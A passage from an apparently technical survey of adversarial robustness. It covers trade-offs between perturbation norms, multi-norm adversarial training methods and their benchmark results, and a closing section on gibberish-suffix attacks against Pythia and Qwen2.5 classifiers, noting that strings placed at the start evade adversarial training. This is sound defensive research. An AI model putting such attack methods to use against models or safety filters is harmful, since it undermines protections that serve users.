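| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training a network on both kinds of change works better overall than training on either alone, but the resulting network is less robust to each kind than a network trained only on that kind.

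### A task in which two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. They used the task in which Tsipras and colleagues had shown that robustness can conflict with clean accuracy. In that task, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can override the many weak features but not the single strong one, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but doing so uses the whole budget and leaves the weak features unchanged. With the numbers used earlier (10,000 weak features with averages of 0.02), two simple classifiers perform as follows.

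| Classifier | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Under $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% |

No classifier can have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, which is what it would get by always answering "$+1$". Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ attacker alters an input of class $+1$ whose strong feature is correct. The result has a strong feature of $+1$ and weak features typical of class $-1$. If the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses the strong feature of an input of class $-1$, the result looks exactly the same, but its correct label is $-1$. A classifier that labels such an input correctly in one case therefore gets it wrong in the other.

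A similar proof covers small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to a place where the classifier doesn't look for it.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are far more complicated than this, and their CIFAR-10 results suggest a milder conflict. The networks trained on both kinds of change reached 100% accuracy in training, so they could resist both on the images they had seen. They did worse on new images, as networks trained for robustness to a single norm also do, and more data might reduce this gap.

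On MNIST the shortfall was much larger. Separate networks reached 91.1% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 78.5% against $\ell_1$ and 71.8% against $\ell_2$, but the best network trained on all three had a union accuracy of 52.4%. It had learned the same thresholds as before, so the gradient attacks used in training again missed its $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ weaknesses.

### Training on several norms at once

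The simplest method attacks every image under each norm and trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss (MAX) or on all of them (AVG). With three norms, this takes roughly three times as much computation as training against one. Stochastic Adversarial Training (SAT) picks one norm at random for each batch. MSD, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, runs a single attack that tries a step under each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

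Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, alternates between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks during training and omits $\ell_2$ attacks. The justification is that a linear classifier that resists every allowed $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ change also resists every weighted average of those changes. With budgets of 12 and 8/255, the averages include every $\ell_2$ change up to a length of about 0.61, more than the usual budget of 0.5. Without them, the guarantee would cover $\ell_2$ changes only up to 0.22. A deep network is only roughly linear near an image, so for networks this argument is a rule of thumb.

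Croce and Hein took the ResNet-18 that had scored 7.7% against $\ell_1$ changes and trained it for just three more epochs with each method.

| Further training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
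| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

All five methods raise union accuracy above 40%, and the differences between the best three are within the variation between runs. E-AT takes about a third as long per epoch as MAX. Its $\ell_2$ accuracy matches that of the methods that train on $\ell_2$ changes, as expected from the geometric argument. Every method reduces the original $\ell_\infty$ robustness somewhat.

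Jiang and Singh (2024) designed *RAMP* to limit that last loss. They found that a single epoch of training on $\ell_1$ examples destroyed much of a network's $\ell_\infty$ robustness. RAMP therefore penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ versions of images that it still classifies correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attack. It also blends in weight updates from ordinary training where they agree with the adversarial ones. A ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch reached 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy. Further training of already robust networks produced union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

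### Rotations, combined attacks and natural corruptions

Training against norm-bounded attacks gives little robustness to rotations. Tramèr and Boneh tested CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who could either make an $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 4/255 or rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had a union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under both attacks) of 8.7%. Training on both types of attack raised this to 65.7%.

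An attacker can also combine the two, using part of each budget on the same image. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of a similarly trained MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Robustness to each of two kinds of change therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to their mixture, even when training included both.

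Norm-bounded training does better in other comparisons. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Training on norm-bounded changes improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter an image in ways other than small independent pixel changes, but training on a semantic attack usually reduced robustness to norm-bounded changes. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the effect on robustness was slightly negative.

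Natural corruptions such as blur, noise and fog are a different test from adversarial attacks, because nobody chooses them to fool a particular network. An ordinary network can handle many noisy photographs and still fail under every PGD attack. Croce and colleagues therefore give corruptions a separate leaderboard on RobustBench.

Jiang and Singh report that RAMP reaches 75.5% accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over five levels of severity, and 26.1% union accuracy against attacks not used in training. The gap shows how much easier it is to classify corrupted images than images altered by a deliberate attack. The 75.5% alone doesn't show that adversarial training helped, because an ordinary network might do as well on the same images. AdvProp's gain on corrupted ImageNet images is better evidence that adversarial examples can help, though AdvProp isn't designed to resist attacks.

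### Misspellings and paraphrases

Studies of substitution training have mostly trained classifiers on one word-substitution attack and tested them on another, and even then the protection often transferred poorly. They therefore give little support to claims that this training protects against misspellings or paraphrases.

Robustness to synonym substitution may transfer weakly to misspellings and paraphrases. BERT splits a misspelled word into several shorter pieces, so the network receives a sequence unlike any that synonym substitution produces. A paraphrase can change word order and sentence structure, which one-for-one substitution does not change.

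### Language models trained against inserted text

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* gives much fuller evidence on another kind of attack, which adds a short string of text and leaves the original wording intact. The study turned language models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training on 20,000 examples of each task. It used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and more recent Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six tasks included detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews and judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful.

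The attacks add 10 or 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), usually gibberish, to the end of the input. One attack tries random strings, a second uses gradients to improve the string, and a third builds it up piece by piece without gradients. The added text almost never changes the correct label, because a spam email with gibberish at the end is still spam. The researchers confirmed this by hand on a sample. Success rates include only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

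Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The training attack grew from 8 search steps in the first rounds to 64 in the last, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped finding adversarial examples. Each round favoured examples that were recent or still had a high loss. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation. They kept any initial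 advantage but did not extend it.

The tests on unfamiliar attacks separate the search from the kind of change:

| Change from the training attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Twice as many search steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| A weaker search without gradients, string still at the end | Robustness carried over at every size |
| String inserted 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones gained slowly or stopped improving |
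| String placed at the start | No model resisted reliably |

Robustness transferred much less when models were trained on a weak attack. Training on random strings reduced the gradient attack's success rate from over 95% to under 75% for small models, and reduced it less for larger models.

The models fail when the string is at the start of the text, even though the attacker uses the same kind of string and the same search. This is possibly because the models process text from left to right, so a string at the start can affect how they represent everything after it, while a string at the end can't affect the words before it. The test at the start took a lot of compute and used only one training run per model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

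At the model sizes tested, more computation favoured the attacker. When a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double its own computation. The attacker's advantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used in training. The advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, a large enough model would take more computation to attack than to defend.
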